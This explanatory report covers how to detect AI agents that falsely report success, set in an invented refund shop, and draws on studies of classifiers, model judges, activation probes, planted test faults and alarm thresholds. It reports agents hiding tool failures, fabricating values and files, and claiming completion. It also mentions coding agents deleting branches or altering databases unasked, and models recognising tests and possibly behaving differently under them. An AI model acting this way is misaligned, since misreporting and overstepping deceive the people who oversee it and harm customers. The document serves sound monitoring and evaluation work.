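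In the τ²-bench test, telecom supplied 3,608 of the 8,146 successes but only 15 of the 616 false successes, so a rule that only ranked telecom runs as safer would reach an AUROC of about 0.71. The judges read a smaller set that Advani balanced across domains, so recognising telecom would have helped them less. The classifier's reported AUROC on the judges' set is 0.834. If the classifier was not trained on those runs, the mixture of domains does not explain the gap between it and the judges.

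Four of the five judges (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) dated from 2024 or early 2025 and were old by the time the paper came out. The newest, Sonnet 4.5, did best.

### Recalculating 72% against 13%

The paper claims that a team reviewing the 10% of runs with the highest scores would find 72% of the false successes with XGBoost and 13% with the best judge. However, according to the paper's own numbers, these two figures come from sets with very different base rates.

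The share of all runs that are both bad and flagged equals the flag rate times precision. It also equals recall times the base rate. Therefore:

base rate = flag rate × precision ÷ recall

| Flag rate | XGBoost: recall, precision | Implied base rate | Judge: recall, precision | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51%, 72% | 7.1% | 6%, 56% | 47% |
| 10% | 72%, 50% | 6.9% | 13%, 58% | 45% |
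| 20% | 89%, 31% | 7.0% | 25%, 55% | 44% |

About 7% of the runs were bad in the classifier's test, compared with about 45% in the judge's. If 45% of runs are bad and the team reviews only 10% of all runs, even a perfect judge can find at most 10 ÷ 45, or 22%, of the bad ones. The classifier's test did not have this limit, because a review of 10% of the runs could include every false success.

The two methods can be compared at the same base rate. When the judge flagged 10% of runs, it gave a false alarm on about 7.6% of good runs (10% × 42% ÷ 55%). If 7% of runs are bad and the team again reviews 10%, interpolating between the judge's published results gives a recall of about 16%, so the classifier still has much higher recall. Precision changes far more. The judge's published precision is slightly higher than the classifier's, at 58% against 50%, but at a base rate of 7% it would be only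 about 11%.

The classifier's 72% would probably be lower on unfamiliar requests. Joining the three published points on its ROC curve gives an AUROC of about 0.91, well above the 0.825 it reached on unseen tasks. This suggests the test included tasks that were also in its training data.

The refund shop also has a lower base rate, with 1,000 false successes in 100,000 weekly runs. Suppose it keeps the threshold that flagged 10% of the test runs. The false-alarm rate at that threshold is 10% × 50% ÷ 93%, or about 5.4%.

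- False successes found: 72% of 1,000 = 720
- False alarms: 5.4% of 99,000 = about 5,300
- Precision: 720 ÷ 6,020 = about 12%

A classifier with 12% precision may still be useful if its alerts go to another automatic check first. No team wants to read 6,000 flagged conversations a week to find 720 problems, but software can easily run 6,000 ledger queries.

### Moving a classifier to a new domain

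The shop can't simply download Advani's classifier. When classifiers were trained on airline tasks and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Words such as "reservation" and the names of an airline's tools are of little use for classifying a shop's runs. Changing the model lowered performance less, with an average AUROC of about 0.90 on model families absent from the training data.

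A small number of local examples restored most of the performance, but only for logistic regression.

| Labelled examples from the new domain, per class | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.657 |
| 10 | 0.736 | 0.565 |
| 50 | 0.788 | 0.512 |
| 100 | 0.827 | 0.538 |

Advani suggests that XGBoost overfitted to the small set, learning accidental details of those examples. The shop should therefore start with logistic regression, even though XGBoost did better in some other tests.

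If 1% of runs are false successes, a random sample needs about 10,000 runs to contain 100 of them. The payment ledger can label most refund runs automatically after a day, so people don't have to read all 10,000. No such ledger exists for improper promises of credit, so a shop that wants to detect them will have to pay people to label examples.

### Reading the model's internal state

All the methods so far depend on text or tool calls, whereas an internal-state classifier uses patterns in the activations of the model that runs the agent. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) built one to detect reports that falsely claim or imply that a task is complete.

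Three small open models attempted a series of tasks with files and web pages. Some tasks were impossible because the file reader was broken, the file was irrelevant, or the requested download was unavailable. Human annotators labelled a report on these tasks false if it hid the problem and honest if it admitted the problem. The data contain 940 false reports, 839 honest admissions and 1,431 genuine successes from a separate group of solvable tasks.

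The classifier works as follows:

1. At each step of the run, it records the activations for the last token (a word or part of a word) of the model's input, in one chosen layer of the model.
2. It joins the activations from the first step, an average of the two or three steps before the last, and the final step. Later steps count more in the average.
3. Logistic regression turns the result into a probability that the report is false.

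The first step matters because it holds the original request. Leaving it out reduced both accuracy measures for all three models.

AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93 on held-out tasks, with recall of 83–88% and precision of 73–78%. The calculation takes less than 0.2 milliseconds once the activations are available, so it can run at every step. On average, runs that ended in a false report already had higher scores before the final message. The shop could use these scores as a warning to stop a message before the customer sees it.

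Xu and colleagues also tested two model judges, GPT-4o-mini and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, giving them the task's files and different amounts of the trace. Their AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, which is better than in Advani's test, though the tasks were different. Giving the judges more of the trace did not reliably help. On the runs of one Qwen model, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.793 with only the final answer and 0.723 with the full trace.

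Giving a judge a stronger model or access to the outside system may not solve the problem either. In the claim-checking tests by Yang and colleagues and by Sanayei and colleagues, judges with one of these advantages still did much worse than systems that checked one claim at a time.

In MCAIR's results, all the false reports came from impossible tasks, whereas 63% of the truthful reports came from solvable ones. A classifier that detected only whether a task was impossible would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.8. The actual scores are higher, so the classifier learned something more, but part of its success may come from detecting that a tool had failed, which the shop can find in the tool-call log.

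The base rate of false reports was also high, at about 29%. The published precision and recall imply false alarms on 10–14% of truthful runs. If only 1% of runs had a false report, precision would fall to 6–8%.

Transfer depended on the task. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier trained without web research examples had an AUROC of 0.498 on web research tasks, no better than guessing. Adding at most 36 labelled examples raised it to 0.842.

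Xu and colleagues then used the score to correct the agent. Whenever it exceeded 0.5, the software sent the agent a message to review its evidence and disclose anything missing. When the prompt told the agent not to give up, these messages cut Qwen3-8B's rate of false reports on the impossible tasks from 80.9% to 19.7%. People labelled the outcomes, so the measured improvement does not depend on the classifier's scores. Replacing "don't give up" with an instruction to report limitations alone reduced the rate to 33.1%, and using both methods reduced it to 9.8%.

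The refund shop should try the instruction first, because it rents its model from a supplier and cannot read the activations unless the supplier provides them. It would also need a new classifier for each new model.

### What AI companies run in production

Large developers do have access to the activations, and two of them described their classifiers in January 2026. Both classifiers are built to detect harmful requests from users, not false reports by agents. Their detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would catch a false report about a refund, but their costs and engineering problems are still relevant.

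*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probes are internal-state classifiers. The table compares a simple probe, which averages its score over the whole input, with the probe the researchers selected for further tests and with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a model judge.

| Error | Simple average | Selected classifier | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
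|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attack requests, short input | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attack requests, long input | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attack requests, spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The simple version failed on long inputs because it averaged over hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one harmful request had almost no effect on the result. The selected classifier instead scores each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. Averaging scores over a long trace could similarly hide a single false sentence.

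The selected classifier costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining it with Gemini, using two thresholds. A run that scores below the lower threshold passes, one above the upper threshold raises an alert, and Gemini classifies those in between. Sending about 8% of runs to Gemini gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

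Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes policy classifiers trained on synthetic examples of what a written set of rules allows and forbids. Anthropic's earlier system read the user's request and the model's reply separately. A classifier that read the two together roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious ways around it, but cost 50% more to run. The shop's classifier should also read both, because "Yes, that's all done" can be harmless or false depending on what the customer asked.

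To reduce compute, the researchers first put a smaller model in front of the main classifier. It passed on only about 10% of traffic but accounted for about 77% of the total compute because it had to process everything. An internal-state classifier avoids most of that compute by reusing activations the monitored model has already produced. The final version passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier and uses about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the single large classifier on everything.

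Cunningham and colleagues ran this version on real traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. At the shop, that would be 50 alerts a week. Some of the flags may have been correct, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of queries. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the classifiers missed. The evidence on misses comes from about 1,700 hours of deliberate attacks, in which testers found one serious weakness.

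### What a second stage gains and loses

Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Code, its coding agent, are closer to the shop's needs because they judge an agent's actions and can approve or block each one so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic introduced them after incidents in which agents did things nobody had asked for, such as deleting remote code branches or trying to alter a production database. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that reports the company's results, the default policy has more than 20 rules, and users can add exceptions and define which systems count as their own.

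| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also cleared some actions that the first stage had rightly flagged. The 17% figure is based on 52 cases, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

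Suppose that a two-stage monitor at the refund shop had the error rates in the first two rows, and that 1% of the 100,000 weekly runs were bad.

| | Runs read | Bad runs flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 100,000 | 934 | 8,415 | 10% |
| After the second stage | 9,349 | 830 | 396 | 68% |

The costly second stage reads fewer than a tenth of the runs, and about two in three alerts are now correct, but the shop misses another 104 bad runs. This trade-off is good if people have to read every alert, but poor if each miss leaves a customer without a refund and the next check is only a database query.

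Anthropic later compared the classifier with human approval, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the share of actions the classifier blocked did not change with session length. According to a post by Hyrax, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while human testers blocked 143 (13.6%). The software developer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. The comparison also needs a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%.

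The shop's best second stage for refunds is a ledger query, because it checks the outcome rather than the agent's description of it. A small classifier can pick out the runs to query first, and refunds claimed in the other runs can wait for the daily check. No ledger records promises of credit, so those runs should go to a policy classifier or to a model judge that is asked one narrow question, such as "Does this message offer store credit?"

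The first stage's threshold should be low in either case, because runs cleared by the first stage never reach the second. The shop's audit sample includes cleared runs, so it can show what the first stage misses.

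## Planting tests with known answers in the live system

The refund shop can't tell from alerts how many failures its monitors missed, and a random audit finds few of them because false successes are rare. A sample of 500 runs would contain about five false successes, far too few to estimate recall. In a controlled probe, the team plants the failures itself, so it knows how many there are. If it plants 60 false successes and receives 45 alerts, the monitors missed 15.

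Engineers have long tested other software by causing faults on purpose, a method called fault injection. In chaos engineering, they do this in production systems to check that the systems can handle the faults. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty messages between agents, explains that many faults are too rare, too dangerous or too dependent on timing to wait for.

### What each kind of probe tests

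| Probe | Example at the shop | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic request | An invented customer asks for a refund on day 45, when the limit is 30 | Whether the agent follows the rule |
| Failing tool | The payment server declines a refund on a dummy order | The agent's self-report and, if that is false, the monitors |
| Marked record | A dummy customer file that no refund requires | Whether the agent stays within its task, and whether the access alarm works |
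| Seeded error | One copy of the returns policy says 300 days instead of 30 | Whether the agent notices the conflict, and whether the monitors catch the wrong answer |
| Altered trace | A finished refund run in which the team changes "paid" to "declined" | The monitors and the human reviewers |
| Paired questions | "Did the payment server confirm the refund?" and later "Is the refund still unconfirmed?" | The self-report |

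A failing tool tests the monitors only when the agent misreports the failure. If the agent honestly reports 50 of 60 declined refunds, the monitors have only ten false successes to find. Altered traces are better for measuring recall because every one contains the failure. But the alteration has to be made in every record the monitors use. If the trace shows "declined" but the ledger still shows the payment, the ledger check will correctly pass the run.

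Security teams call marked records honeytokens. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating them, lists fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and synthetic credentials. No legitimate task needs such a record, so an alert from one deserves attention, although a careless search of all customers could also trigger it. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) plants fake credentials among an agent's real ones and requires that the fakes not prevent legitimate tool use. If the agent never opens the dummy file, the shop learns little about how the agent treats other files.

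The team has to decide in advance what a good agent would do with a seeded error. An agent that repeats "300 days" has followed the document it received, so the probe is fair only if something else in the run, such as the order page, gives the correct limit. The defects that Smyth and colleagues planted in OverclaimBench were easier to score because the agent's task was to find them.

Testers can use paired questions without knowing the correct answers. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because both can share a mistake.

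### A framework for injecting faults

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool that combines OpenTelemetry traces with fault injection. Developers mark the points in their existing software where agents exchange messages, call tools or call a model. They run a task normally to get a baseline trace, then switch on a fault rule and run the task again. A rule can target a particular agent, phase or message channel.

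| Where the fault occurs | Available faults |
|---|---|
| Agent sends a message | Delay, loss, shortened text |
| Agent receives a message | Delay, loss |
| Tool call | Delay, missing tool, timeout, malformed reply |
| Model call | Delay, rate limit, timeout, network error, malformed reply |

The affected step keeps its usual span type and carries extra fields for the fault and the rule that caused it, so an engineer can compare the two traces and see where they diverge.

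The researchers tested the tool with one-second delays on 30 programming tasks, running each task five times per condition. They divided the extra running time by the length of the delay. In a simple system with two agents, this ratio was 1.05 for a delayed model call and 1.30 for a delayed message, so the total slowdown was close to the delay. In ChatDev, a larger system of cooperating software agents, the corresponding averages were 48.1 and 59.2.

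A few very slow runs account for much of those last averages, since the medians were only 13.9 and 6.6. The delayed message had the higher average but the lower median. ChatDev can also take a different path each time it runs, so it is hard to know how much of the extra time the delay caused without comparing two sets of normal runs. The test shows that the tool can inject and record delays, but it did not cover lost messages or malformed replies.

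The list of faults also lacks the one the refund shop needs most, a well-formed reply reporting that the payment failed. Developers can add faults, and this one is worth adding. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that it could get only from a tool, then made the tool return nothing usable. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for refusing. When the tool returned an error status, none of the responses were dishonest, so a team that injected only timeouts would have concluded that this agent was honest. When the tool returned "ok" with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the responses were dishonest.

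### What agents report when something is broken

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 200 tasks that an agent could not complete as asked. The tasks involved disabled tools, irrelevant files or requests for documents that did not exist. GPT-5 judged whether the models' final answers disclosed the problem.

| What was wrong | What counted as a bad report | Average | Lowest | Highest |
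|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reader disabled | No mention of the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| File did not contain the answer | A definite answer anyway | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| File unreadable, with a similar one beside it | Undisclosed use of the other file | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
| No download tool | No mention of the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
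| Requested file did not exist online | No mention of the failed download | 58.4% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

The paper gives an average of 60.7% for the last row, but its results for the individual models average 58.4%. When the file did not exist, agents also fabricated a local copy in about 45% of cases. GPT-5 often wrote such files too but labelled them as synthetic, so the researchers counted it as honest.

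The execution logs sometimes show that the agent had evidence of the problem. One log contains the line "Dose found: None", yet the agent still gave a specific figure. Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition requires only that the final report make the run look more successful than it was. That is close to what the shop means by false success, and meeting that definition does not establish intent.

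These results seem to conflict with Gemini 2.5 Flash's perfect score when its tool returned an error. The disabled tools in this study also returned error messages, yet in half of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro could not read a file, it did not disclose the failure. Many of Guo and colleagues' tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options, which probably explains part of the difference. When the researchers removed that requirement for three of the worst models, the rate of undisclosed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5.

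Newer models are also sensitive to the form of the request. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a request and a failed tool call, and human annotators scored the responses. With ordinary instructions, 25.0% of GPT-5.6 Terra's responses and 34.0% of Claude Sonnet 5's falsely claimed success. Across these two models and a third, the rate was 85.0% when the request forced a choice between fixed answers and close to zero when it was neutral or urgent. The conditions used different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

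The shop should run its probes with the same instructions and forms that the agent uses for customers. If the agent must close every case as "refunded" or "rejected", it has no correct option after a timeout. The shop should add a "not confirmed" option before blaming the model.

Probes can also show whether such a change works. Sethi and colleagues had the model complete a line with "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and the share of dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Zhu and colleagues required separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action, which reduced false reports of success across their six models from 22.8% to 0.8%. But their benchmark contains only failed tasks, so it can't show whether the form also makes agents report failure when they have succeeded.

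### Running a probe

For the invented shop, a safe procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the expected result. For a declined $40 refund, the ledger should show no payment and the agent should tell the customer that the refund failed. If the agent claims success instead, the ledger check should raise an alert within a day. Zhu and colleagues likewise fixed the evidence required for each claim before any model responded, so a persuasive answer could not change the standard.
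2. Keep the probe away from real customers and money. The team uses a dummy customer, the payment server's test mode and a mailbox that it owns. Only the probe's run should be able to retrieve a seeded policy page. If an alert can suspend the agent automatically, someone on duty must be able to reverse that.
3. Randomise the timing. The amount and wording should vary as well, within the range of real requests. If the probes always arrive at nine on Monday, the reviewers will learn to expect them.
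4. Tag the probe where neither the agent nor the monitors can see the tag. The team can keep a separate list of trace identifiers. Because llmmas-otel writes its tags into the trace itself, the shop would have to remove them before the monitors read it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing injected faults, removes its tags for the same reason.
5. Score each layer separately. The team records whether the fault occurred, whether the agent admitted it, whether a monitor raised an alert and whether the reviewer confirmed it. If the agent never called the broken tool, the probe is void, and counting it as a pass would inflate the score.
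6. Remove the probe from business figures. It should not affect refund totals, customer ratings or the data used to train classifiers. The distortion is worst for rare failures. If two real permission breaches occur in a year and the team plants ten, an uncorrected report will show twelve.

Some probes should contain no fault at all. Without them, a reviewer who rejects every planted case will get a perfect score.

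### How much a score can support

Suppose that 45 of 60 altered traces raise an alert. The estimated recall is 75%, but another 60 probes could easily give a different result. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, uses this formula:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share detected, n is the number of probes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table shows the result for the same recall with different numbers of probes.

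| Probes | Detected | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 53% to 89% |
| 60 | 45 | 63% to 84% |
| 240 | 180 | 69% to 80% |

The shop needs about four times as many probes to halve the width of the interval. With 60 probes, it could not tell a monitor with 80% recall from one with 70%.

A monitor that catches every probe may still miss real failures. If it misses a share m of failures, the chance that it catches 100 independent probes in a row is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when m is 3%. At a shop with 1,000 false successes a week, a 3% miss rate would leave about 30 of them unnoticed each week. As a rule of thumb, after n probes without a miss, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ n.

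Both calculations assume that the probes are independent, so they don't apply to 60 copies of one declined payment. Sethi and colleagues dealt with this problem in their 688 main test items, which came from 16 subject areas and shared templates within each area. Treating every item as independent would give an interval of about 11.5% to 16.7% around the overall rate of 14.10%. They resampled whole subject areas instead and got an interval of 8.1% to 20.8%, more than twice as wide.

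Measured recall also depends on the mix of probes. The monitor that caught 45 of 60 might have caught all 30 planted timeouts but only 15 of 30 planted declines. If nine in ten real failures at the shop are declines, its recall on the real mix is about 55% (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50%), not 75%. The team should report recall separately for each kind of failure, or weight the results by how often each kind occurs.

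### Lessons from airport screening

Planted failures may be easier to detect than real ones. Airports have studied this problem with threat image projection, which inserts a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. The planted images also give screeners practice, since people tend to overlook targets they rarely see.

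In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the planted images also found more of the real items. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in the planted-image score.

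But the planted images were easier to detect than the items in the covert tests, of which screeners found only 79%. The researchers warn that someone who detects 90% of planted images should not be expected to detect 90% of real threats. The shop should likewise rely on probe scores more for comparisons than for estimating real recall. If detection of the same probes drops from 75% to 50% after a software update, something has probably gone wrong, even if neither number matches recall on real failures.

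Scores at the airport rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or because they had seen the images before, but the data could not separate the two explanations. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to tell them apart. To reach a basic level of reliability, the airport needed 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. The shop can do the same with its probes, but it should keep a fixed set alongside the new ones. Otherwise, it won't know whether a lower score comes from harder probes or a worse monitor.

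Some planted images also looked wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 planted images. They saw technical flaws in 24% and an unrealistic scene in 26%, such as a gun on top of a purse too small to hide it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34%. Staff may learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. Similarly, if every dummy order at the shop is for exactly $50, a reviewer could learn to recognize them by the amount.

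Copying probes from past incidents makes them more realistic. The shop could replay the kettle timeout with a different customer, product and amount. However, the team can copy only the incidents that somebody noticed, and those may be the easier ones to detect.

### When a model recognises the test

An AI model may recognise a probe, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them to identify which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. The best was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, so current models may do better.

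The researchers treat these scores as an upper bound on what models notice without being asked, provided the models answered honestly. The evaluation transcripts also came from standard benchmarks, and a probe copied from a real refund should be harder to recognise as a test.

Measuring unprompted awareness is harder. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's attempt to compare how often its model mentions being tested during evaluations and during real use. A higher rate in evaluations suggests the evaluations look artificial, but the report notes that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports that concern. In all six models it studied, a classifier could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts from the model's activations, with an AUROC above 0.7.

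The evidence on whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing models' internal awareness of a test changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most a small effect on their answers. Recognising a test and acting on that recognition may be separate abilities, according to work cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Even so, an outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

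For the refund shop, the main risk is that the agent reports failures more honestly when it suspects a test, which would make its measured rate of false success lower than the real one. The request itself can reveal the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that some awareness may be unavoidable in tests of high-stakes tasks that models do not yet perform in practice. The shop can avoid this problem by planting ordinary requests, such as a $40 refund, rather than implausible ones, such as a $40,000 refund for a kettle.

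The agent cannot notice that a trace has been altered, because its run is already over. A model judge could still recognise altered traces, since it reads finished transcripts, as the models in EvalDetectBench did. The shop can check by mixing planted and real traces and asking the judge to tell them apart. An AUROC near 0.5 would suggest that the judge cannot distinguish planted traces from real ones.

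The team should ask in several ways whether a trace looks like a test, because wording affects the answer here too. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the same benchmark transcripts, it almost never identified a test when asked about the motive for the conversation, but usually did when asked where the conversation came from. The team should also make its altered traces from runs by the current agent. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and the effect remained after another model rewrote the last few messages.

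The shop can check whether its probes are too easy by comparing the share of probes the monitors catch with the share of real failures they catch in the audit sample. Suppose the monitors catch 54 of 60 probes, or 90%, with an interval of 80% to 95%. An audit of 1,200 random runs then finds 12 false successes, of which the monitors caught six, or 50%, with an interval of 25% to 75%. The intervals don't overlap, so the probes are almost certainly easier than the real failures. If the monitors had caught nine of the 12, the intervals would overlap and the shop would need a larger audit to tell.

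## Combining the signals and setting the alarm threshold

By the end of a refund run, the shop may have a fault report from the agent, a claim check and a classifier alert, and these will often disagree. The team needs to combine them into a single probability that the run is bad, and decide how high it must be before someone reviews the run.

### Turning signals into a probability

Suppose the shop reviews its runs and finds the rates below, which are invented. A bad run here is a false success, although the agent may still report a problem on the internal form.

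| Signal | Share of bad runs | Share of good runs | Likelihood ratio if present | Likelihood ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports a fault | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Record contradicts a claim | 70% | 2% | 35 | 0.31 |
| Classifier alert | 60% | 5% | 12 | 0.42 |

The likelihood ratio is the share of bad runs that show a signal divided by the share of good runs that show it. Fault reports appear in 20% of bad runs and 1% of good runs, so their ratio is 20. The absence of a fault report has a ratio of 80% ÷ 99%, or 0.81. A signal with a ratio of 1 would not help distinguish bad runs from good ones.

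These ratios multiply odds, not probabilities. At a base rate of 1%, there is one bad run for every 99 good ones, so the odds of a bad run before any signal arrives are 1 to 99.

odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each signal

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

A fault report alone raises the odds to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. Counting runs gives the same answer, because 200 bad runs and 990 good ones contain a fault report, and 200 is about 17% of 1,190. Without a fault report, the probability falls only to about 0.8%, because most bad runs have no fault report either. If the record contradicts a claim and the classifier raises an alert, but the agent reports no fault, the odds are 1/99 × 35 × 12 × 0.81, or about 3.4, a probability of about 77%.

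Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent once we know whether a run is good or bad. Among bad runs, the classifier must alert equally often whether or not the agent reports a fault, and the same must hold among good runs. If so, the week's 100,000 runs divide as follows.

| Fault reported | Claim contradicted | Classifier alert | Bad runs | Good runs | Probability that the run is bad |
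|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 84 | 1 | 98.8% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 336 | 98 | 77.4% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 56 | 19 | 74.9% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 36 | 49 | 42.6% |
| No | Yes | No | 224 | 1,862 | 10.7% |
| No | No | Yes | 144 | 4,802 | 2.9% |
| Yes | No | No | 24 | 922 | 2.5% |
| No | No | No | 96 | 91,247 | 0.1% |

### Where to set the threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule: estimate the probability of each outcome, then choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Reviewing a run costs the shop $2, whatever the reviewer finds. If the run is bad, the review avoids a loss of $50. A review is therefore worthwhile when

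probability × loss avoided > cost of review

With these figures, the threshold is $2 ÷ $50, or 4%. The shop reviews the runs in the top five rows of the table, which contain every contradicted claim and every fault report that comes with a classifier alert. This catches 736 of the 1,000 bad runs and raises about 2,030 false alarms, for a precision of about 27%.

Many classifiers use a default threshold of 50%. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, from the software library scikit-learn, warns that this default is most likely not optimal. At the shop, a 50% threshold would raise precision to 80% but catch only 476 bad runs. If each bad run caught is worth $50 and each review costs $2, the 4% threshold is worth about $31,300 a week and the 50% threshold about $22,600.

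The choice of threshold can also make one monitor look better than another. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the small model Kev-4B had a better F1 score than larger judges on web-agent runs, but it was no better at ranking good runs above bad ones. When the researchers raised Kev-4B's threshold to match the 81.8% precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, Kev-4B's recall fell to 29.3%. A team should compare monitors at the thresholds it would use.

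The $50 saving is the hardest figure to estimate because it depends on what happens after the alert. If the customer has usually complained before anyone reads the alert, a review might save only $10. The threshold would then be 20%, and the shop would stop reviewing contradictions not accompanied by another signal.

*RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, shows that an alarm can be of little use if the response to it doesn't help. For the two strongest robot policies, no monitor demonstrably reduced costs compared with never intervening. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise the cost of intervention, five of eight configurations raised no alarms on new data. Most of these monitors had passed the usual tests of detection and timing.

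Elkan also warns against economically incoherent cost tables. It is easy to count the same $50 twice, as a loss when the shop misses a bad run and as a gain when it catches one. That would halve the threshold to 2% and add 5,892 reviews a week, which would cost about $11,800 and avoid only $8,400 in losses.

### Axelsson's argument about false alarms

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows how severe the base-rate problem becomes when bad events are very rare. Intrusion detection software searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagines a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion.

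| Share of intrusions detected | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Axelsson concludes that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. For an alert to be right half the time, its likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false-alarm rate) must equal the number of good cases for each bad one, which is 99 at the shop and about 50,000 in his example. Raising recall from 50% to 100% therefore only doubles the ratio, but cutting the false-alarm rate to a thousandth multiplies it by a thousand. None of the shop's three signals reaches 99 alone, but a contradiction and a classifier alert together reach 420, which is the main reason to combine them.

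He assumed his rates and treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect. Some of the detectors he reviewed came close to the required false-alarm rate, but others missed it by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

The same calculation applies to model judges. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk and planted faults in correct runs. A judge that read only the customer's request and the agent's reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the clean ones. If 5% of runs were faulty, only 9% of the runs it flagged would be faulty.

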